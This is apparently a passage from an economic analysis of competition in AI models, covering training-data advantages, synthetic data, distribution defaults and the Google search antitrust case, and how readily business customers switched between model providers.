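Several developers nearly caught up with OpenAI during 2024, although ChatGPT had far more users than its rivals and OpenAI could train on many ChatGPT conversations. This suggests that the conversations did not give OpenAI a large and growing advantage. The evidence is only indirect, since OpenAI might have fallen behind without them.

A chatbot's logs may improve it only modestly. The chatbot wrote the answers in them, so those answers contain little information that the model lacks. The new information is in what people ask and in any sign of whether they liked the answer.

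The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which training a model on Chatbot Arena visitors' conversations and votes roughly doubled its win rate on a related test. That test measured how well the model pleased similar users making similar requests.

A company can also get useful examples without users. De la Rosa and colleagues had research assistants prepare nearly 5,000 instructions with answers. Training on these improved all four of their main models and seemed to narrow the gap between the models trained with and without publishers' text. If a few thousand examples help this much, each of the next million conversations probably adds much less. Records of programming sessions may be an exception, because they often show whether the code worked.

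Only the owner of a large chatbot could test the value of its full logs. The owner would have to train the same model twice, once with all of the conversations and once with a small sample of them, and compare the results.

### YouTube and video

Owning YouTube seems to have given Google little advantage in text models, since OpenAI reportedly transcribed the videos anyway. Kandpal and colleagues later transcribed 470,000 hours of YouTube video legally, using only channels that publish original videos under an open licence.

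A transcript leaves out everything on the screen, so a rival training a model to understand or generate video would have to copy the videos themselves. That takes far more bandwidth and storage than copying transcripts and is harder to hide. The footage may be useful even without descriptions. Xu, Turki and colleagues cite a controlled study in which training on images alone, before training on images paired with text, improved image understanding on most groups of tests. If the same is true of video, Google could use far more of its library than just the videos with good captions.

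OpenAI showed its video generator, Sora, in February 2024, three months before Google announced Veo, so the order in which the products appeared doesn't suggest that YouTube's videos gave Google a decisive advantage. But showing a product first is little evidence of which company could improve faster afterwards. Measuring any advantage from YouTube's videos would require training the same model with and without them, and only Google could do that without breaking YouTube's rules.

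### How synthetic data turns compute into data

Synthetic data are training examples that a model produces. A developer can have a model write textbook-style explanations, as Microsoft did for Phi, or rewrite poor web pages more clearly. Where a program can check the answers, a model can also produce correct solutions that nobody has written before.

Suppose that a model solves a certain maths problem in 10% of its attempts. If it tries k times, the chance of at least one correct solution is

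1 − (1 − 0.1)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one correct solution is 57% in 8 attempts and 99.9% in 64. The developer keeps the correct solutions and trains the model on them, so it has used compute to produce new data.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is similar, except that the developer adjusts the model after each batch to make correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. In one experiment by Xu, Turki and colleagues, the model answered 64 problems eight times each in every step, for 200 steps, or about 102,000 attempts at 12,800 problems. The problems came from a public collection.

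Developers can generate synthetic text instead of licensing similar human text, which limits what the owner of the human text can charge. At OpenAI's November 2024 price for GPT-4o output, generating a trillion tokens would cost $10 million, a sixth of what Google paid Reddit each year. A developer with its own model and chips might pay less.

Model-generated text can't supply yesterday's news, the results of an unpublished clinical trial or the plot of an obscure novel, so owners of such information keep their bargaining power. Where no program can reliably check a model's answers, mistakes may end up in the training data. To generate the data, a developer needs a capable model of its own or access to a rival's. The legal position on using model-generated text is also uncertain, which is why Kandpal and colleagues left out text by models that had trained on unlicensed work.

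Where synthetic data work, they make chips more important, because a start-up with a good archive but few chips could not produce nearly as much synthetic data as OpenAI.

### From small models to the frontier

The controlled experiments used far less compute than frontier developers did. The table shows the experiments' training compute, calculated with the usual formula, alongside Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

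| Experiment | Training compute (operations) | GPT-4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, first comparison | 9 × 10²⁰ | 23,000 |
| De la Rosa and colleagues | 1.1 × 10²² | 2,000 |
| Kandpal and colleagues, larger run | 8.4 × 10²² | 250 |
| Li and colleagues, final model | 1.1 × 10²³ | 200 |
| Apertus 70B, first version | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |

Apertus comes close to GPT-4's scale, but its developers did not train a second 70-billion-parameter model with the blocked sites included, so it can't show how much excluding them hurt performance.

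The effect of private data could grow or shrink with scale. Larger models memorize more of their training text, and in Jia and Nagaraj's study Books3 helped Llama 70B but not Llama 8B. Experiments on small models may therefore underestimate the value of rare text. But larger models also train on much more public text, and the Norwegian experiment suggests that additional sources then make less difference.

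Anthropic scored higher than Meta in the rankings of late 2024 despite having no large platform of its own, which is consistent with the view that a developer didn't need one. But both companies had used pirated books, so the rankings don't show that public web pages alone were enough. If books improved frontier models, most of the leading developers benefited about equally, and a newcomer that respected copyright would have been at a disadvantage.

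Frontier developers are in the best position to measure whether privately held data made models better. Meta, at least, has tried to do so in its LibGen experiments, but the results became public only through court filings.

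## How much did existing products and defaults help win consumers?

Google, Microsoft, Meta and X already had hundreds of millions of users or more in 2023, and all four offered those users an AI assistant. OpenAI had no comparable audience when it released ChatGPT. Yet at the end of 2024, people used ChatGPT far more than any of the four companies' assistants. Existing products made it easy to get people to try an assistant, but few of those people seem to have made it their main one.

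### What an existing product can do for an assistant

A company with a popular product can preset its assistant on phones or in browsers, so that people don't have to install anything. It can bundle the assistant with the product at no extra charge to existing users. It can also let the assistant use the files, messages or search history that the company already holds.

Making a product the default has won users before. In the 1990s, Internet Explorer's share rose from 20% to 90% at internet providers that made it the default browser, but only from 20% to 30% at other providers, according to Network Law Review's *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions*. The providers that agreed to make it the default were not a random sample, but such a large difference is hard to explain without the default.

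Bundling works mainly through price. Someone who gets an assistant free with Windows will pay $20 a month for another only if it is worth at least $20 a month more to them. But ChatGPT also had a free version, so a free bundle did not undercut it. Microsoft and Google charged extra for the assistants in their office software, which might have replaced a ChatGPT subscription. Copilot in Office cost businesses $30 per user per month from November 2023 and individuals $20 per month from January 2024. Google charged almost the same for similar features in Gmail and Docs.

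Personal files are harder for a rival to match. An assistant that can read someone's email can look up when their flight leaves, which training on public text cannot make possible. From September 2023, Google let people connect its chatbot to their Gmail, Docs and Drive. OpenAI had no such files, but in 2024 it began to let ChatGPT remember details from a user's earlier conversations.

### What each company did

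The table shows when each assistant became available to the public and how many people or devices its owner could already reach. The counts of people and devices are the companies' own.

| Assistant | Main dates | Existing channel |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot (first called Bing Chat) | Bing, February 2023; Windows, September 2023; Office, November 2023 | Over 1 billion Windows devices |
| Google Gemini (Bard until February 2024) | Own website, March 2023; Android app, February 2024 | Over 3 billion Android devices |
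| Meta AI | US test, September 2023; wider launch, April 2024 | Over 3.2 billion people a day on WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger |
| Grok | Paying X subscribers, December 2023; all X users, December 2024 | About 600 million people a month on X |
| ChatGPT | Website, November 2022; iPhone app, May 2023; Android app, July 2023 | None |

Most incumbents used their channels cautiously at first. Bard was a separate website that people had to seek out. When Google brought Gemini to Android, most phone owners had to choose it in place of the older Google Assistant. X kept Grok behind a subscription for a year, so most of its users could not try it. Meta went further in April 2024, when it put its assistant in the search bars of its four main apps in more than a dozen countries.

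In May 2024, Google launched AI Overviews in the US, placing AI summaries above the results on its search page, its strongest channel. People see them without choosing to use AI. A Google executive testified that US searches had since grown by 1.5–2%, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in *United States v. Google*. That suggests AI Overviews helped Google keep people on its search engine, but it is little evidence of whether they would choose Gemini over ChatGPT.

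### ChatGPT's growth and Bing's disappointment

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website. A million people signed up within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024 and 300 million in December 2024.

An expert witness in the Google case thought that most ChatGPT queries came from desktop computers. This may have helped OpenAI, because anyone can open a website on a desktop, and the court had found that defaults affect people's choices less there than on phones.

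Bing offers a rough test of how much distribution mattered, because its chatbot ran on OpenAI's own models. Microsoft launched the chatbot on 7 February 2023 with an early version of GPT-4. It was free, whereas ChatGPT offered GPT-4 only to subscribers, so Bing arguably had the better free model. Bing also had an established audience, which Microsoft put at more than 100 million daily users in March.

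Bing's share of web searches still hardly moved. According to the web-traffic firm StatCounter, it was about 3% worldwide in January 2023, 3.4% that December and about 4% at the end of 2024. The *Pre-Analysis Plan* for a search-engine experiment by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2024) cites StatCounter data that put Google's share at 92% in 2023. StatCounter counts the visits that search engines send to websites, so it misses conversations with Bing's chatbot that end without a click.

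Microsoft also restricted the chatbot itself, which makes Bing a less clean test of how much an existing audience helps. It kept a waiting list until May 2023, at first required people to use its Edge browser, and cut conversations to five turns after early users got strange and sometimes hostile answers. Microsoft lifted or relaxed these limits during 2023, but Bing's share still rose by only about one percentage point in two years.

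### Monthly users, weekly users and queries

In December 2024 Meta said its assistant had almost 600 million monthly users, and OpenAI said ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users. These figures don't show that Meta AI was twice as popular as ChatGPT, because someone who uses an assistant once a month is counted in every monthly total but in only about one in four weekly totals.

Meta published both numbers in August 2024, when Meta AI had 400 million monthly users and 185 million weekly ones. Suppose that each user was either a regular, who used it every week, or an occasional user, who used it once a month. If R is the number of regulars in millions and Q the number of occasional users, then

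R + Q = 400

R + Q ÷ 4.3 = 185

The solution is about 120 million regular users and 280 million occasional ones. Real habits are more varied, but the monthly total probably included many people who rarely used the assistant.

Meta AI's weekly users were close to ChatGPT's 200 million that month. But ChatGPT's users had opened its website or app, usually to ask it something, while Meta AI's may have tapped a button in WhatsApp out of curiosity or typed into a search bar that also led to the assistant. Counting queries avoids some of this problem. The US District Court for the District of Columbia published two sets of internal estimates, one from Google and one from OpenAI.

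| Assistant | Daily queries, 28 March 2025 (Google's estimate) | US market share, December 2024 (OpenAI's estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | about 85% |
| Meta AI | over 200 million | – |
| Gemini app | 140 million | 7% |
| Grok | 75 million | – |
| DeepSeek | 50 million | – |
| Perplexity | 30 million | about 5%, together with Copilot |
| Claude | – | 3% |

ChatGPT received about 71% of the queries in Google's estimate. OpenAI said at the end of that month that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, or about 17 queries per person per week. Meta had reported 700 million monthly users of its assistant in January. At 200 million queries a day, they averaged about nine queries each per month.

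Both sets of estimates have weaknesses. Google was arguing in court that the market for AI assistants was highly competitive, so it had a reason to present Gemini as a small player. OpenAI's estimate seems to leave out Meta AI. But both companies put ChatGPT far ahead of Gemini despite their different interests, so that ranking is probably right. DeepSeek had no existing consumer product, yet within a few months people were asking it two-thirds as many questions as they asked Grok.

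### Apple puts ChatGPT in Siri

OpenAI eventually got a built-in placement too. On 10 June 2024, Apple announced that it would add ChatGPT to its writing tools and its voice assistant, Siri. When ChatGPT might give a better answer, Siri would ask the user's permission to send it the question. Users would not need an OpenAI account. Apple had more than 2 billion devices in use, but only its newer phones, tablets and computers could run the feature.

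Apple released its ChatGPT integration on 11 December 2024, a week after Sam Altman had announced 300 million weekly users. The agreement therefore can't explain ChatGPT's growth up to that announcement, except through publicity. The agreement is better evidence that a popular product can attract distributors. According to the court, Apple compared several AI products before choosing OpenAI's, and receives a share of revenue. OpenAI also made agreements with T-Mobile, Yahoo and the search engine DuckDuckGo.

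Perplexity, a less famous company whose chatbot answers questions with links to its sources, got worse terms. It persuaded Motorola to install its app on new phones, but the app would not appear on the home screen, and people could not start it with a voice command.

### Paying people to use Bing

Usage figures alone can't show whether people use a preset product because they prefer it or because it is the default. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested this for search engines. They recruited 2,354 US desktop users, 96% of whom used Google for most of their searches, and recorded their searches through a browser extension. The experiment ran from January to March 2024, according to its registration, Allcott's *Default Effects in Web Search* (2025), so it began almost a year after Bing introduced its chatbot.

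The researchers assigned people at random to a control group or to one of three treatments:

- **Active choice.** People chose a default search engine and got help setting it up. Only 1.2% of Google users chose Bing.
- **Switch bonus.** Most people in this group were offered $10 to use the other search engine for two weeks, after which they chose freely. Of the Google users, 58% accepted and switched. A third of those who switched then decided to stay with Bing.
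- **Default change.** People were offered $10 to change their default for two days, with no reminder to change it back. Of the Google users, 81% accepted. Among those who did, 46% were still using Bing two months later.

The bonus therefore led about 19% of the Google users who were offered it (0.58 × 0.33) to try Bing for two weeks and then choose it without further payment, compared with 1.2% of those who were simply asked, without that experience. Two-thirds of the people who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected. The default change also worked partly because people left it in place. When asked why they still used Bing, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered.

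Allcott and colleagues then used a model of the market to estimate what would happen under other conditions.

| Change | Effect in the US desktop market |
|---|---|
| Remove inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs | Bing's share rises from 11% to 24% |
| Ask Chrome users to choose when they install the browser | Bing gains 1.3 percentage points |
| Make Bing the default in every browser | Bing gains 39 points, but consumers lose the equivalent of $73 each a year |
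| Make Bing the default, then ask people to choose later | Google loses 15 points, and consumers are about as well off as before |

Google would keep about three-quarters of the market even if people knew both Google and Bing well and paid attention. So most people seem to prefer Google, but its default position keeps many of them from learning that they might like Bing. The study's participants were paid survey-takers with more education and income than the average American, and they may have cared more than most people about a $10 payment. Microsoft supplied some of the data, and three of the five researchers had worked for its research division. A fourth had consulted for Google in legal cases.

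### How far this applies to chatbots

People probably misjudge chatbots they have never used, just as Google users misjudged Bing, so anything that gets them to try one for a couple of weeks may win some of them over. If so, the incumbents' buttons and search bars helped mostly by getting people to try their chatbots.

Inattention probably helps default chatbots much less than default search engines. A browser sends whatever people type into its address bar to the default search engine, so someone who never thinks about search engines may use it many times a day. Chatbots had no close equivalent in 2023 and 2024. A Copilot button on the Windows taskbar did nothing until someone clicked it, and a person who wanted ChatGPT could go straight to its website. AI Overviews came closest to a search default because people saw them when they searched as usual.

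Google and Bing were also close substitutes for many people. Offering $1 raised Bing's share to 31% among people who had used Google. Someone who relies on one chatbot for writing or programming may need a bigger reason to switch.

### *United States v. Google*

Judge Amit Mehta ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in web search. Google had paid browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default, under contracts that were in effect exclusive. About half of all US searches began in places these contracts covered, and another 20% came through copies of Google's Chrome browser that people had downloaded themselves. Google paid its partners more than $26 billion in 2021, and an estimated $20 billion went to Apple in 2022. Mehta found that the contracts deprived rivals of the searches, and therefore the data, that they needed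 to improve.

No witness at the original trial described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but by the 2025 remedies hearings chatbots were central to the case. In its September 2025 opinion, the US District Court for the District of Columbia extended several of its remedies to generative AI.

| Question | Decision |
|---|---|
| May Google pay partners to preset Gemini? | Yes |
| May it require them to carry only Gemini? | No |
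| May it withhold its app store, or payments for search, from partners that don't carry Gemini? | No |
| Must it share search data with chatbot companies? | Yes, some data, if they plan to compete with its search engine |
| Must it offer people a choice of search engine on its own devices? | No |
| Must it sell Chrome? | No |

Mehta included chatbots because he did not want Google to repeat its "anticompetitive playbook" with Gemini, and because he saw them as the most serious challenge to Google's search monopoly in years. Apple executive Eddy Cue had testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of AI chatbots. OpenAI had asked Google for access to its search results so that ChatGPT could give up-to-date answers, and Google had refused. The ruling requires Google to supply search results to qualifying competitors for five years, largely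 on ordinary commercial terms.

The competition from chatbots also made Mehta more cautious. A ban on all payments could have opened the market, but it would have taken money from companies such as Mozilla, whose Firefox browser depends on it. He cited an earlier version of Allcott and colleagues' study as evidence that forcing a different default on people could harm them. He also thought AI companies had the money and technology to compete with Google for defaults. He said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover. He thought choice screens were pointless because they had changed Google's share in Europe by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

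Google then tried to keep the freedom to license Google Maps or YouTube to a phone maker on condition that the phone also carried Gemini. Mehta refused this in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the final judgment on 5 December. He also ruled that default contracts must end after one year, since Google's older contracts had been hard to leave. The judgment lasts six years.

These limits came too late to affect competition in 2023 and 2024. Google's contracts restricted Android partners' freedom to install and promote rival assistants, and Google waived those terms for three partners only weeks before the 2025 hearings. Without those terms, ChatGPT might have grown even faster on Android.

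Google filed its appeal in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). Google argues that Apple and Mozilla chose its search engine because it was the best for their users, MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports. The government also appealed, arguing that Mehta made a legal error when he rejected a ban on payments, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports.

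### Brand and habit

ChatGPT's lead among consumers outlasted OpenAI's clear lead in quality. Several rivals had comparable models from early 2024, yet ChatGPT's weekly users tripled between November 2023 and December 2024. OpenAI estimated that Claude had only 3% of the US market, although its models ranked close to OpenAI's. Gemini, with a similarly strong model and Google's wide reach, had 7%. Gemini and Claude differ in many ways besides reach, but it is hard to argue from these figures that Google's channels helped more than OpenAI's early start.

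A well-known name probably explains part of that advantage. In a survey of six countries for Oxford University's Reuters Institute in spring 2024, about half of internet users had heard of ChatGPT. Two to three times as many people had used it as had used Gemini or Copilot, the next most popular assistants. Many ChatGPT users had little reason to try another assistant. If they were like the Google users in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, they would have underestimated the alternatives, and few would have switched just because someone asked them to choose.

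Most of ChatGPT's users came to it directly, which in effect gave OpenAI its own distribution channel. This channel was cheap, whereas Google spent billions of dollars a year to be the first place people went with a question. But ChatGPT's users could also switch easily, because no contract or phone maker kept them from going to a rival's website.

OpenAI also kept improving the product. In May 2024 it made GPT-4o available to free users, with limits, and its models were often first in the Arena that year. Some people therefore stayed because they had compared chatbots and preferred ChatGPT. Paying ChatGPT users to use Gemini or Claude for two weeks, and then letting them choose, would show how many had stayed out of habit.

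## How easily did business customers switch models?

A business could quickly point its software at another developer's model, but checking that everything still worked took much longer. Businesses adopted new models fast, but many of these moves were upgrades to the same developer's next model. Far fewer customers chose cheap open-weight models than would be expected from their prices and test scores alone.

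### Where businesses buy models

The simplest way to buy access to a model is through the developer's own API. According to *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge a flat price per token with no volume discounts. A customer can therefore move part of its work elsewhere without paying more per token for the rest, unless it has negotiated private terms.

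Many businesses instead buy from a cloud company that already stores their data. Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex each offer a catalogue of models and add the charges to the customer's existing bill. A third option is a router, a service that connects customers to many developers' models through one API. The largest, OpenRouter, charges a 5.5% fee when customers buy credits, and can send a request to a second model if the first is unavailable.

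| Route | Leading closed models on offer, late 2024 | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | That developer's | New supplier |
| Microsoft Azure | OpenAI's | Existing cloud account |
| Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic's | Existing cloud account |
| Google Vertex | Google's and Anthropic's | Existing cloud account |
| OpenRouter | Nearly all | One new supplier for all models |

Closed models generally cost the same from every provider. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found five services offering Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. But any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model and set its own price. DeepSeek-V3 had 16 competing hosts on OpenRouter in 2025, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5.

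### What switching involves

A business can usually redirect its requests to another model easily, but adapting its prompts, the instructions it sends with each request, is harder. It has often spent weeks adjusting them to suit one model. Another model may respond to the same prompt with longer answers or skip a step, so engineers have to rewrite the prompts and then test the new model on a large sample of past requests.

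Some software also depends on features that differ between model developers. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI began to guarantee that answers would follow a data format chosen by the customer, as Techzine reported. A customer that relied on this guarantee would need extra checks before switching to a model without it.

At larger companies, security and legal staff must also approve a new supplier before it can handle customers' data. Many of these companies have committed to spending a certain amount with a cloud provider, or hold credits that only work on its cloud, so a model from outside its catalogue costs them extra. Buying through a cloud catalogue avoids most of these problems, and using a router avoids the work of connecting to each API separately, but customers must still rewrite their prompts and retest.

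Whether switching is worthwhile depends on how much a business uses the model:

monthly saving = (old price − new price) × tokens per month

Nagle and Yue put the average price per million tokens, weighted by use, at $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open-weight ones. If switching from closed to open-weight models costs $50,000 in staff time, a company that uses 10 billion tokens a month would save $16,300 a month at these prices and recover the cost in about three months. A company that uses 100 million tokens a month would save $163 a month and need more than 25 years to recover it.

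### The Azure and OpenRouter records

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of business purchases. It uses daily Azure records of how much each firm used each model between July 2023 and June 2025. It also uses OpenRouter data on prices since July 2023 and on the number of tokens each model handled during 2025. A shorter version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, uses only the OpenRouter data and reports the same main findings on prices and turnover.

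Each source has a serious gap. Azure's closed models came almost entirely from OpenAI, so its records can't show a firm leaving for Claude or Gemini. OpenRouter offers nearly every model, but Nagle and Yue estimate that it handles about 1% of the market or less. Its customers are mostly young software companies, programming accounts for nearly half of recent use, and people who choose a router presumably want to be able to switch, so they probably switch more readily than a typical bank or hospital. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and a third also works at Amazon, although the OpenRouter figures come from public pages.

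### New models replaced old ones quickly

On OpenRouter, a leading model usually kept first place for only a few months. The ten most popular models of December 2025 handled about 60% of tokens that month, about 30% in September, and none in February, before any of them had been released.

The leading developer changed too. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% in early 2025, Google's passed 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took first place after it released a cheap programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, in August. No model led in every kind of work. On average, programmers used more capable models than people who wanted translations did, so a developer could lose one group of customers and keep another.

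Changes in market share exaggerate how many customers switched, because total use was growing so fast. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) compared the use of competing models before and after three launches on OpenRouter, and Demirer and colleagues extended the analysis to six launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed, so the new model's users were mostly Anthropic customers upgrading, with few coming from its rivals.

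Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 grew quickly without any visible drop in the use of other models. Grok's growth came partly from a promotion that made it free in a popular programming app. Claude Sonnet 4 continued to grow as before, so xAI gained market share mainly by adding new use rather than taking it from other models.

These comparisons cover only about 20 days on either side of a launch, and they have no control group. If a large app joined OpenRouter in the week of a launch, its requests would look like an effect of the new model. The comparisons would also miss customers who spent three months testing before they switched.

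Azure's customers upgraded quickly too. When GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, the share of firms using each of the two most popular older models immediately began to fall steeply. Those firms could keep their cloud, their supplier and much of their code.

### Most firms relied on one model

The share of Azure customers using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But most firms that used several models still sent over 90% of their tokens to one of them. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms were mainly experimenting with the others.

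That is plausible, but upgrades would produce a similar pattern. A firm halfway through moving from GPT-4 to GPT-4o counts as a user of two models, even though both come from OpenAI. The data may also make firms look more loyal than they were, because a company that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude on Amazon appears in Azure's records as a customer with one model.

A firm that relies on one model may still be able to leave it. A second model that has passed the firm's tests can serve as a backup and make a threat to switch credible, even if it handles few requests. The Azure figures show which models processed the tokens, but a developer considering a price increase would also need to know how easily its customers could switch.

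### Why cheap open-weight models did not win more customers

Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score on a combined index of tests. Closed models still handled most of the tokens on OpenRouter, though it is uncertain how high the open-weight share rose. According to the paper's introduction, that share was consistently below 30%, but the paper's monthly figures show it rising from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and returning to 25% by December. The investor Tunguz (2025), also using OpenRouter's data, reports a stable share of 22–25% with a brief peak of 35%.

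Demirer and colleagues also estimated how strongly customers react to price. Different hosts charge different prices for the same open-weight model, so the researchers could compare prices without differences in quality affecting the result. They estimated a price elasticity of 1.11, meaning that a 1% lower price brings about 1.1% more use. At that elasticity, a host that halved its price would handle about 2.2 times as many tokens (2^1.11 ≈ 2.2).

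That is a surprisingly weak response for identical models. Under Bertrand competition, a slightly cheaper host would take every customer. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, which explains some of the gap, and the day-to-day comparison may miss customers who take longer to respond. The estimate is also quite uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. OpenRouter's own software automatically sends many requests to cheaper hosts, so part of the response does not come from customers' decisions.

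The estimate uses only open-weight models, because closed models had almost no price differences to compare. It therefore can't show how many customers would leave GPT-4o or Claude for a cheaper model.

Nagle and Yue compared the use of open-weight and closed models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Open-weight models handled about 20% of tokens but brought in 4% of revenue. After adjusting for price and test scores, they were used 63–88% less than closed models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was used far more than Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, although Qwen3 scored higher on a set of difficult science questions (75% against 67%) and did better at programming. Qwen3 also cost less, at $0.18 per million input tokens compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1.

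To estimate what such choices cost buyers, Nagle and Yue took each closed model in each week and looked for an open-weight model that was both cheaper and better on a given test. Where they found one, they calculated what customers would have saved by moving all their use to it. The median result across several tests and ways of choosing the replacement was a saving of 70.6% of total spending. Applied to an estimated market of $35.1 billion in 2025, this gives

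0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion a year

The market total is the least reliable number in this calculation. Nagle and Yue started from an estimate of $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025 and assumed exponential growth, which gave $26.5 billion for the second half, about three times as much. They also assumed that the whole market behaves like OpenRouter. Other market estimates and replacements give results from $20 billion to $48 billion.

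Customers may also have had good reasons to pay more, such as the cost of retesting, a need for reliable support, or worries about using a Chinese model, so the whole saving should not be counted as waste. Test scores leave out much of what matters in a long programming session. Nagle and Yue describe their figure as the value that customers place on such unmeasured factors. (Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.) If the estimate is even roughly right, a competitor needed much more than a better score and a lower price to win a business customer.

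Open-weight models have since gained ground on OpenRouter. Tunguz reports in *Yeltsin in the AI Aisle* that by mid-2026 the open-weight GLM 5.2 handled 495 billion tokens a day, against 200 billion for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures cover only two models and don't measure revenue, but customers' reluctance to use open-weight models in 2025 may have been partly temporary.

### The price of OpenAI's main model

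OpenAI's list prices fell in three steps between March 2023 and August 2024. The last column assumes that 80% of a customer's tokens are input, as *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies* does.

| Model and date | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $30.00 | $60.00 | $36 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | $10.00 | $30.00 | $14 |
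| GPT-4o, May 2024 | $5.00 | $15.00 | $7 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | $2.50 | $10.00 | $4 |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the list price of input fell by 92%, that of output by 83% and the combined price by 89%. The last cut came with a new version of GPT-4o (The Decoder, *OpenAI cuts GPT-4o prices and quadruples output tokens*), and the price was unchanged at the end of 2024. In an essay quoted by Willison, Sam Altman later claimed that the price per token had fallen about 150-fold between the two models, but list prices fell 12-fold for input and 6-fold for output.

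Customers got most of these reductions only by changing models. The original GPT-4 still cost $30 and $60 in the summer of 2024, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*. A business still using it because it had not retested its software with a newer model was paying nine times the combined price of the new GPT-4o for a less capable model. Demirer and colleagues calculate that, weighted by use, the prices of closed models in general changed in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models.

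The lowest price for a given level of capability fell much faster than the price of OpenAI's main model. By Demirer and colleagues' measure, the price of matching GPT-4 dropped about 1,000-fold in two years. But OpenRouter customers mostly used falling prices to get better models rather than to pay less. The average price they paid stayed fairly stable in 2025, at around $1 per million input tokens, while the typical model they used became more capable.

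### Competition or lower running costs?

A developer may cut its price because its running costs have fallen or because it has accepted a smaller margin. The two causes are hard to separate, since competition also affects how much of a cost saving reaches customers. In the textbook case of a straight-line demand curve, a monopolist passes on only half of a cost reduction, while developers in close competition would have to pass on nearly all of it.

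In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate the causes of falling prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They measured the cost of reaching a given test score, which accounts for some models using more tokens than others. Their key assumption is that hosts of open-weight models always charge close to running cost. If so, the fall in open-weight prices reflects cheaper computing, and if prices across the whole market fell faster, the difference reflects shrinking margins.

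The table applies this method to their estimates for the cheapest models at each level of performance. The rows multiply to give the total.

| Cause | Science questions, yearly fall | Competition mathematics, yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller margins | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| More efficient models and software | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

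Efficiency is the largest cause in both columns. The estimate for margins is much less certain because the statistical ranges for open-weight models and for all models overlap heavily. Open-weight hosts may also have cut their margins as their number on OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 a year later. If so, the method counts some of the effect of competition as efficiency.

Most of the price drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o happened before this period, so the timing of the cuts is more informative. OpenAI cut the input price by two-thirds in November 2023, before any other developer had clearly matched GPT-4. Pressure from equally good models can't explain much of that cut, although OpenAI may have wanted to attract customers before rivals caught up. Two more cuts in 2024 together reduced the input price by another three-quarters, after Anthropic and Google had caught up. The August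 cut brought GPT-4o below Gemini 1.5 Pro, which cost $3.50 for input and $10.50 for output, according to Techzine.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, also finds a change in May 2024, when GPT-4o and the cheap DeepSeek-V2 appeared, and interprets it as the start of price cuts driven by competition. But the test uses only 60 prices and can't distinguish a price war from the arrival of models that were cheaper to run. In Du's own breakdown, better software and model designs account for essentially the whole fall in costs.

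Later price cuts suggest that both causes still mattered. Willison's *o3 price drop* reports that OpenAI reduced the price of its o3 model by 80% in June 2025 without changing the model, and that an employee credited engineers who had made it cheaper to run. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, three weeks after launch. It again cited efficiency, but Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also points to pressure from cheap Chinese models. Lower running costs probably made most of the price falls possible, while competition made it risky for a developer to keep the savings.

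### How far did a cloud channel protect a developer?

Selling through a cloud platform protected a developer mainly from rivals whose models the platform did not offer. Azure did not sell Claude in 2023 or 2024, so a firm that used Azure for everything and wanted Claude 3.5 Sonnet for programming had to approve another supplier and might have had to spend money outside its Azure commitment. This gave OpenAI some protection even when a rival's model was better for a particular job. Anthropic had the same kind of protection on Amazon Bedrock, which did not sell GPT-4o.

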